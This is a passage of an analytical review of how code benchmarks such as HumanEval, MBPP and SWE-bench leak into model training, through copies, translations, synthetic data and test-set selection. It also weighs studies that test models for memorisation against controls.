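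Other copies of HumanEval problems include the answers. BigCode's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack* describes an extension of HumanEval that republishes each problem's prompt, reference solution and tests, and adds human translations into JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. The extension also includes a version of each solution with a deliberate bug, such as leaving out the step that turns negative differences into positive ones, and a version of each prompt that begins "Write a Python function". *Eval*, another collection on the same website, puts a HumanEval prompt inside a request to a chat model.

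Translations vary in how much of the original text they keep. The C++ version in Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets*, which mirrors a set covering 22 programming languages, still has the English description as a comment. joshcarp's *has_closest_elements.evy* gives a solution in Evy, a small teaching language, with no description. Only its name and its two test cases, which use HumanEval's lists and thresholds, show where it came from. A filter that searches for HumanEval's descriptions would miss this file.

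Training a model on a benchmark translated into another programming language can raise its score on the original. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama on HumanEval translated into C, its score on the Python version rose from 36.0% to 48.2%. Training on translations into five languages raised it to 67.1%.

People also publish models' answers to benchmark problems. One public dataset pairs the `has_close_elements` prompt with a completion, apparently by a model, that compares only neighbouring numbers. This completion passes both examples in the prompt but fails two of the seven official tests. In the list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]`, for instance, it misses the two 2.0s because they are not next to each other. A model trained on this dataset could learn the wrong answer, so copies that result from a benchmark's release do not always raise scores.

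These pages also contain the problem, so a developer who excludes OpenAI's own file from a training set has excluded only one of many copies. The pages do not prove that any particular model trained on the problem.

### Direct leakage

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere searched public GitHub repositories for every HumanEval prompt to estimate how many copies exist. Each prompt appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests they came from forks, or copies of a whole repository.

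Despite these numbers, some researchers still assume that models are uncontaminated by HumanEval. *LNE-Blocking* (2025), which proposes a way of evaluating contaminated models, makes this assumption about Llama 2, CodeLlama, CodeGen and Llama 3.1, and notes that OpenAI wrote the problems by hand to keep them out of training sets. Writing problems by hand protects a benchmark only against overlap with material that already exists. By the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three years after HumanEval's release, every prompt had dozens of copies on GitHub.

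Matton and colleagues also describe a less visible kind of direct leakage. Outsiders who test a commercial model send the benchmark problems to the company that runs it. If the company later samples the requests it has received, has people write good answers to them and trains on the result, the benchmark enters the training data without anyone downloading it. The requests may be paraphrased or reformatted, which makes them harder to filter out.

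As evidence, Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system HumanEval prompts that broke off early. They told it that the text came from HumanEval. One prompt stopped at "count the number of", and the system continued with "uppercase vowels", although the function's name, `count_upper`, suggests only uppercase letters. They state that the output matched the reference solution exactly, but the completions they print are mostly problem descriptions, and some lack a detail. This one omits that only vowels in even positions count. The result is good evidence of exposure, but it does not show whether the problem reached the system through customers' requests or through one of the copies on GitHub.

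### Leakage through synthetic data

Developers now train code models on large numbers of exercises written by other models. In a typical pipeline, models write problems and solutions, and a program keeps the solutions that pass generated tests. If the model that writes the problems has seen HumanEval, or if someone gives it HumanEval problems as a starting point, it can produce new versions of those problems.

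Matton and colleagues found several problems closely resembling HumanEval's in evol-instruct, a set of about 110,000 prompts with model-written answers. HumanEval's `make_a_pile` asks how many stones are in each level of a pile, and evol-instruct has a function of the same name, also about a pile of stones, with one extra input to make it harder. HumanEval's `x_or_y` returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. Evol-instruct has a C++ version with a completely reworded description, but it keeps the function's name and both examples, one of which sets n to 7, x to 34 and y to 12. Two people are unlikely to have chosen these numbers independently, even if both thought of a function that depends on whether a number is prime.

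Other matches are harder to interpret. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a small model trained partly on about 880,000 synthetic Python exercises. One exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line, and one HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list. Their solutions have the same structure. The phi-1 researchers searched the descriptions for shared runs of 13 words and found matches for four HumanEval problems, all of them false positives. When they compared code structure and embeddings together, they found similar exercises for 71 of the 164 problems at the strictest setting. However, finding the closest pair is a standard exercise, so the one about holes may not have come from HumanEval.

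The same uncertainty appears in *ReMaRL* (2026), which trains models on KodCode, a large set of synthetic coding problems. In a subset of about 10,000, the researchers found a near-duplicate of HumanEval's problem 117 with a different solution. They set aside 156 problems in total but warn that many are uncertain matches or common elementary exercises. They also looked at the training code that other projects had released for KodCode. One project's code loads every row without checking for overlap, and two others omit the code that loads the data. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the models trained on the near-duplicate.

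To see whether such data changes scores, Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data for Cohere's Command R Refresh model. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set the researchers had written themselves.

This pattern fits leakage, since evol-instruct resembles HumanEval far more than it resembles LBPP. But LBPP's problems are also harder, so a model that had only practised easy exercises might improve on HumanEval and not on LBPP. Matton and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible. The number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, so a large enough synthetic set may cover most of them without copying any.

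### Choosing models by their test scores

A public benchmark can also distort results even when none of it appears in the training data. Developers produce many versions of a model, for example by saving checkpoints during training or trying different mixtures of data, and release only one. If they choose the version with the highest HumanEval score, they are selecting partly for luck, so that score tends to overstate the model's ability.

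Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of HumanEval-like problems. On a set of 164 problems, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{164}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which comes to about 77%. The developer would announce 77% for a model that is no better than the other 19, and on fresh problems it would fall back to 70%. Versions of the same model usually solve many of the same problems, so the real gain is smaller than this.

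Selection can also do harm when the differences between versions are real. If one mixture of training data produces a model better at short Python functions and another produces a model better at large projects, a developer who looks only at HumanEval and MBPP will always keep the first model. That model's scores are accurate for short functions but become a worse guide to everything else.

Matton and colleagues compare this practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They also consider the defence that developers could treat HumanEval as a development set, which exists for making such choices, and regard customers' use of the model as the real test. But a development set is useful only if it resembles real use, and customers rarely ask for functions like `make_a_pile`.

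Whether selection on test sets counts as contamination depends on the definition. Matton and colleagues include it because they define contamination as any procedure during model training after which the test problems are no longer unseen. Such selection adds nothing to the training data, so neither searching that data nor testing for recall can detect it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code quality, also names synthetic data and selection on test sets as sources of leakage.

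### A new benchmark, also published

LBPP consists of 161 Python problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. Cohere's annotators all had experience of competitive programming. They could take inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online, but could not copy an exercise, and they had to write problems that a strong internal model could not solve. Reviewers checked that each prompt was hard to find by searching the web, and rejected about a third of the proposed problems for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

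All 28 models that Matton and colleagues tested did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval. These are five of them:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% |
| Command R+ | 65% | 61% | 22% |

The drops in score do not measure leakage, because the annotators made LBPP harder on purpose. The drops may also be unfair to some models. If the internal model was related to Command R+, the annotators in effect selected problems that Command R+ was likely to fail.

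Changes in the models' ranking are more informative. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval, 2 points ahead of GPT-4o, but was 13 points behind it on LBPP. LBPP has 161 problems, so a 13-point gap between any one pair of models is unlikely to be chance, although a few large shifts are to be expected among 28 models. Mistral Large may have been overfitted to HumanEval, or it may be weaker on hard problems. Scores on LBPP and the older benchmarks still correlate strongly, so in 2024 HumanEval was still of some use for telling strong models from weak ones, despite any leakage.

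Cohere then published LBPP, with its solutions, on Hugging Face. Matton and colleagues write that this "will make future leakage impossible to control" and that they see no reason why LBPP should avoid the contamination that affected HumanEval and MBPP. They considered keeping it private or letting people use it only through a server, but judged that an open benchmark is more useful and easier to trust. The claim that LBPP is uncontaminated therefore applies only to models whose training data was collected before its release in July 2024. A model with a 2026 cutoff may have been trained on LBPP, as it may have been on HumanEval.

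### A natural experiment with training cutoffs

The effect of publication is hard to isolate with HumanEval because all its problems came out at once, so a model's training data ends either before all of them or after all of them. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) therefore used Codeforces and Project Euler, two websites that had been publishing new problems for more than a decade. Project Euler sets mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number.

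The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They used 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that cutoff and 1,378 from after it, along with 765 Project Euler problems from before and 72 from after. For Codeforces, the models wrote programs, and the researchers recorded the share of test cases each program passed. For Project Euler, the models had to give the answer directly.

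For each problem, Roberts and colleagues also counted how often its title or number appeared in public GitHub repositories that mention the website. They then fitted separate regressions for problems from before and after the cutoff, predicting the pass rate from this count and the problem's official difficulty. If the models had learned answers from GitHub, pass rates should rise with the number of mentions for problems from before the cutoff, but not for later ones.

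The table shows odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means that the number of mentions makes no difference.

| Model and website | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206–1.749) | No problem solved |
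| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986–1.567) | No problem solved |

Each ratio corresponds to an increase of one unit in the logarithm of the count, or 2.7 times as many mentions if the logarithm is natural. If GPT-4 has a 30% chance of solving a problem, its chance on one with 2.7 times as many mentions would be about 31% on Codeforces and 39% on Project Euler. The Codeforces effect is small, though some problems have hundreds of times as many mentions as others.

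For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the link between how much people post about a problem and how often the model solves it disappears completely after the September 2021 cutoff. This is much stronger evidence of contamination than a simple correlation. If the link arose only because people post more about easy or well-known types of problem, which a model would solve more often even without having seen them, it should persist after the cutoff. Difficulty lowers the pass rate in both periods.

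The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear. Its confidence interval after the cutoff, 0.998 to 1.030, includes the earlier value of 1.025, so the link may not have changed. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have trained on some later data. The intervals may also all be too narrow, because the regression treats a problem's test cases as independent trials, even though a wrong program tends to fail many of them together.

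Neither model solved any Project Euler problem published after the cutoff, possibly in part because the newer problems are harder. But these puzzles are meant to be solved by writing and running a program, and the models had to give the numerical answer without running anything, so a correct answer to a difficult puzzle is itself a sign of recall.

Some findings do not fit a simple account of memorisation. Roberts and colleagues also asked the models for a problem's title, given its number, and found that how often the problem was mentioned on GitHub made no difference to their success. The models were worse at recalling Codeforces' topic tags for problems with more mentions. The researchers point out that tags are not part of the problem's description, so people who copy a problem may leave them out. That would explain a lack of correlation better than the negative correlation they found.

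### How to tell that release was the cause

Roberts and colleagues could compare problems published before and after a given date. For a benchmark released all at once, we have to rely on other evidence. The evidence is clearest when a model reproduces material that did not exist before the release. If OpenAI wrote a reference solution in 2021 and a model reproduces all fifteen lines of it, the model very probably learned it from OpenAI's file or a copy. This argument fails for one-line solutions.

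Incidental features of the benchmark, such as misspellings, arbitrary example numbers and the order of the problems, are useful for the same reason. They do not follow from the task, so a programmer who solved it independently would not reproduce them. The inputs 7, 34 and 12 in evol-instruct's version of `x_or_y` are an example.

A jump in scores at a benchmark's release date is weaker evidence of contamination by itself, because newer models are also more capable. It has to be compared with the change in scores on similar unpublished problems. If scores rise by 40 points between two generations of models on the public problems but by 25 on equally hard private ones, the release might account for the other 15 points.

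The four benchmarks differ in how much of their content was new when they came out:

| Benchmark | When the answers became public | What the release added |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Mostly with the release in 2021 | Descriptions, reference solutions, tests and their order |
| MBPP | Many before the release, on tutorial sites | Workers' wording, sets of three tests, numbering |
| EvalPlus | Mostly with the original benchmarks | Corrected solutions and many more tests |
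| SWE-bench | When each project merged the fix | A list of tasks, matched issues, fixes and tests, published attempts |

HumanEval is the clearest case. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued past problem 67, which contains the misspelling "examble", and wrote out problems 68 to 70 in order. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced problem 67 with the same misspelling. OpenAI created this sequence, so the models could not have learned it from a source older than the benchmark. Some of HumanEval's solutions match older code, but that code is mostly very short and does not come with HumanEval's problem descriptions.

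The release did not affect every model equally. Siddiq and colleagues looked for OpenAI's original dataset in The Stack and did not find it. They also used a program that detects copied code to compare the output of several models with the reference solutions. SantaCoder, StarCoder and WizardCoder, all of which build on The Stack, produced no exact copies and hardly any copies with changed names. CodeGen-2.5 and GPT-3.5 produced more. They conclude that the first three models have no contamination problem with HumanEval, which goes too far. According to Matton and colleagues, WizardCoder trained on evol-instruct, and a search for copied solutions would not detect a HumanEval problem that a model had reworded and solved in a different way.

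Only some overlap with **MBPP** can be traced to its publication. Code like its minimum-cost path solution was probably on GeeksforGeeks first, so a model that writes this code may have learned it there. Matton and colleagues found a synthetic exercise in evol-instruct that, like one in MBPP, asks for the perimeter of a square, but this match does not show that the exercise came from MBPP. The combination of a worker's sentence, three particular tests and a particular solution is much more distinctive. ERNIE reproduced this full combination for 9.2% of MBPP's problems, and those copies almost certainly came from the published benchmark. The other three models did so for 0.4% or less.

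EvalPlus republished prompts that had already been public for two years, so a model that recites a HumanEval+ prompt could have learned it from HumanEval. Only the corrected solutions and added tests can indicate that a model learned from EvalPlus. ERNIE reproduced the prompt and reference solution for 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval but only 6.1% in HumanEval+. For MiMo, the figures were 73.8% and 7.9%. Since the prompts are nearly the same, the difference must lie mainly in the solutions. Both models had evidently learned OpenAI's versions, and even the few matches with HumanEval+ may be problems where the two solutions are identical. For MBPP+ the figure was 7.4%, close to the 9.2% for MBPP, as expected if EvalPlus left most of MBPP's solutions unchanged.

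SWE-bench is the hardest case because every gold patch was public before the benchmark. Once it was released, developers knew which few thousand GitHub fixes would be tested and could find each issue alongside its fix and tests. People have since also published models' attempts at the tasks. OpenAI notes that the benchmark and the underlying projects are widely used and discussed, which makes contamination difficult to avoid.

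Some models can reproduce a SWE-bench task when given only its identifier, such as django__django-11099. This does not prove that they trained on the benchmark. The identifier combines the project's name with the number of a GitHub pull request, so a model could have learned what pull request 11099 changed from Django's own records.

Better evidence would come from choices that only the benchmark's makers made. OpenAI describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, whose pull request fixed three separate issues. SWE-bench's task description includes only one of them, although the tests cover all three. If a model were asked what the pull request was meant to fix and recited only that issue, word for word, it would be repeating the benchmark's description rather than the project's.

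## Signs of memorisation in what models produce

When a model's training data is private, outsiders have to look for memorisation in its output. The best evidence is a detail that the prompt does not determine, such as an arbitrary parameter name or the wording of a comment.

Models can still guess many such details, so a test also needs a control set of similar tasks that the model cannot have memorised. Suppose a model names the faulty file for 70% of a benchmark's bug reports without seeing the project. If it does so for 65% of equally hard reports written after its training cutoff, memory of the benchmark's tasks explains only about 5 percentage points of its score. If it does so for 40%, the gap to explain is 30 points.

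### Copied and reworded answers on HumanEval and MBPP

In 2024, Siddiq and colleagues searched for copied HumanEval solutions by having five models write 20 programs per problem and running NiCad, a program that detects copied code. As a control, they repeated the experiment with prompts whose spelling, formatting and style they had corrected, because the corrected versions could not have been in the training data. The table gives the number of problems, out of 164, for which each of three models produced a copy. Each column also counts the stricter kinds of copy in the columns to its left.

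| Model | Prompts | Exact copies | Copies with changed names | Loose copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 4 | 11 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | Corrected | 3 | 11 | 42 |
| CodeGen-2.5 | Original | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| CodeGen-2.5 | Corrected | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| StarCoder | Original | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| StarCoder | Corrected | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Siddiq and colleagues write that the corrected prompts led to no more copies than the originals, but GPT-3.5 produced loose copies for ten more problems when given the corrected prompts. If the published wording had triggered recall, the corrected prompts should have produced fewer copies. A simpler explanation is that the clearer prompts helped GPT-3.5 write correct programs, which tend to look alike when they are short. Its share of correct programs rose from 24.9% to 27.5%. The search also misses a lot, because NiCad needs at least five lines of code and so cannot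 detect a memorised one-line solution.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, changed the prompts much more. They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks, on the theory that a memorised answer depends on the exact wording. A small change should then make performance collapse, whereas a model that understands the problem should get worse only gradually. For code generation, they had a language model reword each prompt to five different degrees and put the versions in order of distance from the original. If m is the model's average performance on a version, the sensitivity score is the largest fall from one version to the next:

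$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

A model that scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35 on successive versions has a sensitivity of 0.45, the fall from 0.85 to 0.40. Because the formula uses only the largest fall, random variation between answers raises the sensitivity.

MBPP produced higher sensitivity than the other code-generation benchmarks across the models. Memorisation does not easily explain this, because HumanEval did not stand out even though every one of its prompts has dozens of copies on GitHub. Djiré and colleagues point out that high sensitivity can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge. MBPP's one-sentence prompts may also contribute, since rewording them can easily lose the one detail that matters. The researchers also suggest that a model may tolerate small changes to a text it has seen very many times. If so, low sensitivity could make the most heavily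 memorised benchmark appear the least memorised.

StarCoder allows a partial check of the method, because Djiré and colleagues list both APPS and CodeContests among the model's training data. StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far above its scores on the other code-generation benchmarks, as the theory predicts. Its sensitivity on CodeContests did not stand out, so the method probably missed a benchmark in the model's training data.

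### Naming the faulty file

SWE-bench tasks contain many more details that a prompt can leave out. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a project's name and the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

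The study used SWE-bench Verified and five other sets of tasks as controls. The table shows averages over the ten models. The last column leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement, because either would reveal the answer.

| Tasks | Number | Average accuracy | Range | Average without paths in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 60–76% | 59% |
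| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 64% | 57–71% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 217 | 50% | 43–59% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 46–56% | 37% |
| RefactorBench (restructuring tasks in Python) | 39 | 34% | 17–51% | 33% |
| SWE-bench C# (an internal set) | 75 | 25% | 20–36% | 12% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, 76%. The abstract of *The SWE-Bench Illusion* gives 53% as the best result on projects outside the benchmark, but the paper's chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

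RefactorBench and the C# set are poor controls. RefactorBench's task descriptions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for SWE-bench Verified, so the models had far less information to work with. The C# tasks are in a different language, with different conventions for naming and organising files.

Models' slightly higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than on the other SWE-bench tasks are also weak evidence of memorisation. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation of the best-known tasks, but the human review for SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. For a single model, a difference of 3 or 4 points between sets of 500 and 200 tasks could also be chance. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o did better on the other tasks, scoring 66% against 62%.

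The 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues from the same projects is much harder to dismiss. It is more than four times the standard error for a single model, appears in all ten models, and widens slightly without the issues that contain paths.

### Familiar projects or familiar repairs

Some of these answers require only ordinary knowledge. If an issue is about a problem with Django's username validators, anyone who knows how Django arranges its files can easily guess `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The models might therefore do well just from having learned about famous projects, without having memorised any task.

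The results for newer issues count against this as a full explanation. Accuracy on them falls to 50%, the same as on pandas, NumPy and the other outside projects. If the models' advantage came from knowing how Django and scikit-learn arrange their files, most of it should have carried over to new issues from those projects. The drop also undermines Liang and colleagues' conclusion that models have become specialised in the 12 SWE-bench projects, because a specialised model should do better on new issues from those 12 projects than on issues from elsewhere.

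The age of the issues therefore seems to matter more than the project. An old issue and its fix have been linked on GitHub for years, so a model can learn which file the fix changed. But newer issues may also be harder for reasons unrelated to recall. A project may have moved or added files since the model's training cutoff, so the model cannot have learned the right path. The newer set may also contain a different mix of projects, whose file names may be easier or harder to guess.

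Even if the models do remember old repairs, the test does not show whether they learned them from the benchmark or from the projects' own history. Finding out would require running the same test on old issues that SWE-bench left out from the same 12 projects. Jimenez and colleagues discarded about 9,000 candidates in the last round of filtering. Many of those failed to install, but they could still be used because the test needs only an issue and the name of a changed file. If models named the file as often for the discarded issues as for the SWE-bench ones, the projects' public history would be enough to explain the results.

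### Rewriting the repaired function

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave eight of the models the issue and the faulty file, but deleted every function that the gold patch changes. The models had to write the missing functions. The researchers then measured what share of the five-token runs in a model's answer also occur in the repaired function. This measure is strict because changing one token in the middle of a 104-token function changes five of its 100 runs.

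| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues, same projects | Other Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6% | 16.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 35%" overlap comes from Claude 4 Opus alone, and four of the eight models were below 15%. All eight had more overlap on SWE-bench Verified than on newer issues from the same projects.

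Liang and colleagues argue that a model can hardly derive a function's exact text without knowing its inputs or description. However, the prompt includes each function's name, and code elsewhere in the file may call the function, which would reveal its inputs. A more serious problem is that most of a repaired function is usually old code. A model that had memorised the pre-repair version of Django would therefore also reproduce much of the repaired function, and a normal SWE-bench test supplies that old code to the model.

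The researchers therefore also measured overlap with the faulty version. For Claude 4 Opus on SWE-bench Verified, this was roughly 29%, about 6 points lower than the 35% overlap with the repaired version. Most of the 35% thus reflects text that the faulty function already contained. For the other Claude models, the difference was about 3 to 5 points. Even this small difference is not all recall, because any correct repair, including one produced without recall, resembles the repaired version more than the faulty one.

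On the newer issues, six of the eight models produced code that was closer to the faulty version than to the repaired one. This would be expected if they had memorised the code as it stood when their training data ended. They may also have solved fewer of the newer issues.

In a third experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the models only the lines before each change in the gold patch and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage verbatim in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. The researchers call this substantial evidence of contamination, but they report it only for SWE-bench Verified, without a control. Some changed passages are also very short. In the Django username task, the line just before the change names the validator, and the next line sets its pattern. A model that has memorised the current version of Django will write the repaired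 pattern, even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

These tests can also give different results for the same model. O3-mini had the lowest textual overlap, yet it named the faulty file in 68% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model may have memorised where a repair was made without being able to reproduce it, so a low score on one test does not rule out memorisation of another kind.

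### OpenAI's questioning of three models

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, django__django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django added the parameter and reasoned that the code it had been given might predate the change and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes, so the example is good evidence of recall but does not suggest that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark.

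Some names that a task's tests require are easier to guess. The tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. The same line imports `get_visibility`, so a programmer following the project's style might well choose the right name. If a model chose it, that would be much weaker evidence of recall than the `edit_only` case with GPT-5.2.

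To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, the procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the model for up to 15 turns. It could change its instructions and questions, and could write the opening words of the model's answer.
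3. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For answers rated "strong", another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away.

OpenAI staff then reviewed strong examples by hand and published one for each model. They differ a good deal in what they prove.

GPT-5.2's example is the Django login task, in which it produced the new condition, either from memory or by guessing, but put it before a fallback step instead of after it. On a website where people log in with an email address, the username can be empty until the fallback step fills it in. GPT-5.2's version would stop before that step and lock those users out.

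GPT-5 told Claude Opus 4.5 that a change to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, had stopped an automatic conversion of data, and asked it for the file, the function, the code and the comment above the code. Opus gave all of these correctly, including the two-line comment word for word. Nobody could infer that wording from the question, so this is strong evidence that Opus had memorised the passage. However, the passage was old code that the gold patch deletes. SWE-bench gives every model that code anyway, and the question had already revealed that the patch removed the conversion.

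Gemini 3 Flash was given only an identifier, django__django-11099. Its output named the username validators, described the problem with line breaks and included the fix for both places with the correct line numbers. This is the strongest of the three examples because the prompt contains almost nothing to guess from.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. The examples support that, at least for the underlying code. They do not show how common recall is, because the company did not publish the share of tasks that produced a strong result. With 15 attempts per task, some short repairs will also come out right by luck. If a model had a 2% chance of guessing a repair on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at least once would be

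$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 0.26$$

For a rough comparison, OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But SWE-bench Pro patches are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, which makes them much harder to reproduce in full even after the same exposure. The restructuring tasks in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) involve changes about 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified and twice as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, which implies that a typical SWE-bench Pro patch is about 15 times as long as one in SWE-bench Verified.

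*Schrödinger's Code Repository* gives rates per task. The researchers first showed a model only the identifier and a few pieces of the issue, then revealed the rest piece by piece, from general to specific. After each round, human experts checked the answer for content from the hidden patch that was not yet in the prompt. They recorded whether the model had recalled a file or symbol, the logic of the repair, or actual patch or test content.

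The experiment had no newer tasks as a control. In the study by Liang and colleagues, models named the right file for 39% of newer issues even when the text contained no path, so much of the overall leakage rate of more than 65% could be informed guessing. The rate of at least 18% for patch or test content is more convincing evidence of memorisation, but it also includes short repairs that become easier to guess as the experts reveal more of the issue.

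### What recall from a task number shows

All three of OpenAI's published prompts contain the task's identifier. Apart from SWE-bench's double underscores, an identifier contains only a project's name and a pull request number, so the recall may still come from the project's own records.

When OpenAI asked Gemini for the full task text word for word, Gemini got the title slightly wrong and wrote that the issue proposes the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The real issue, which SWE-bench uses as its task description, proposes `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The pattern with `^` appears only in the final repair. Gemini therefore seems to have memorised the repair better than the description, and may have made up the description from the repair. A model that had memorised the benchmark's own file should have been able to reproduce both, so these mistakes suggest that Gemini learned the repair from Django's history,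 though one imperfect recitation isn't enough to establish this.

Researchers could test directly whether a model's recall comes from SWE-bench by asking it about Django pull requests of the same age, some in the benchmark and some not. They could also ask about each one twice, once with the SWE-bench identifier and once as an ordinary pull request. If the model recalled only the pull requests in SWE-bench, or only when it saw the benchmark's format, the benchmark would be the likely source. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

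### Comparing answers across sessions

Another approach is to check whether a model gives the same answer each time. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions each. The method assumes that a model produces the same patch every time if it is recalling the solution, but different patches if it is reasoning. Song set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but small variations in how the computers run still produce different answers.

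Three of the tasks were from OpenAI's published examples, three had suspected faults in their tests, and three were controls with no sign of contamination. In the runs summarised below, the model saw only the issue text. Diversity is 0 if all five patches are identical. Similarity to the gold patch is a BLEU score between 0 and 1.

| Task | Diversity | Similarity to gold patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
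| django-11451 (login) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.5 s |
| django-11099 (username) | 0.000 | 0.911 | 5.5 s |
| astropy-13236 (data conversion) | 0.451 | 0.297 | 16.8 s |
| Three controls | 0.581–0.714 | 0.211–0.414 | 16.5–21.4 s |

For the two Django tasks, Opus 4.6 wrote the same patch five times without first analysing the problem. The patches applied cleanly, although the model had not been shown the files. To write a patch that applies, a model needs to know the surrounding lines, so this is evidence that Opus 4.6 had memorised parts of Django.

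It is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the repairs. The username issue states both the cause and the solution, so a model that simply followed it would also write the same short patch every time. Song combines the measurements into a contamination score:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,\bar{g} + 0.3\,(1 - d) + 0.2\,(1 - \sigma_g)$$

Here g is the average similarity to the gold patch, d is the diversity, and σ is the spread of the similarities. A new task with only one sensible one-line repair would get the maximum score of 1, because all five answers would match the gold patch and each other. The controls do not reveal this problem, because Song chose tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards solve. Easy tasks written after the training cutoff would have been a better control.

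Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine cases, with a p-value of 0.012, but this comparison groups the tasks by how the model behaved in the experiment. Song moved one task from the group with faulty tests to the contaminated group because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and moved the Astropy task to the genuine group. With the original groups, the three suspected tasks do not have the three highest scores, and the same statistical test gives a p-value of 0.048.

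Song calls the Astropy task a false positive in OpenAI's analysis, but the two results don't conflict. OpenAI tested Opus 4.5, not Opus 4.6, and found that it could reproduce the old code from memory. A model can do that and still have to work out how to repair the code.

### Comparing patches with the reference

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI looked for memorisation in ordinary test runs of *SWE Atlas*. They compared agents' successful patches with the reference patches, using the Jaccard similarity of the added lines. On restructuring tasks, the average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

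The researchers conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but they understate the overlap with the reference on restructuring tasks. The "third to a half" of added lines they describe as shared is an average Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines in the two patches combined. If two patches each add 100 lines and share 68, they contain 132 distinct lines, so their similarity is 68/132, or about 0.51. For patches of equal length, an average of 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines are shared, and 0.35 means that about half are.

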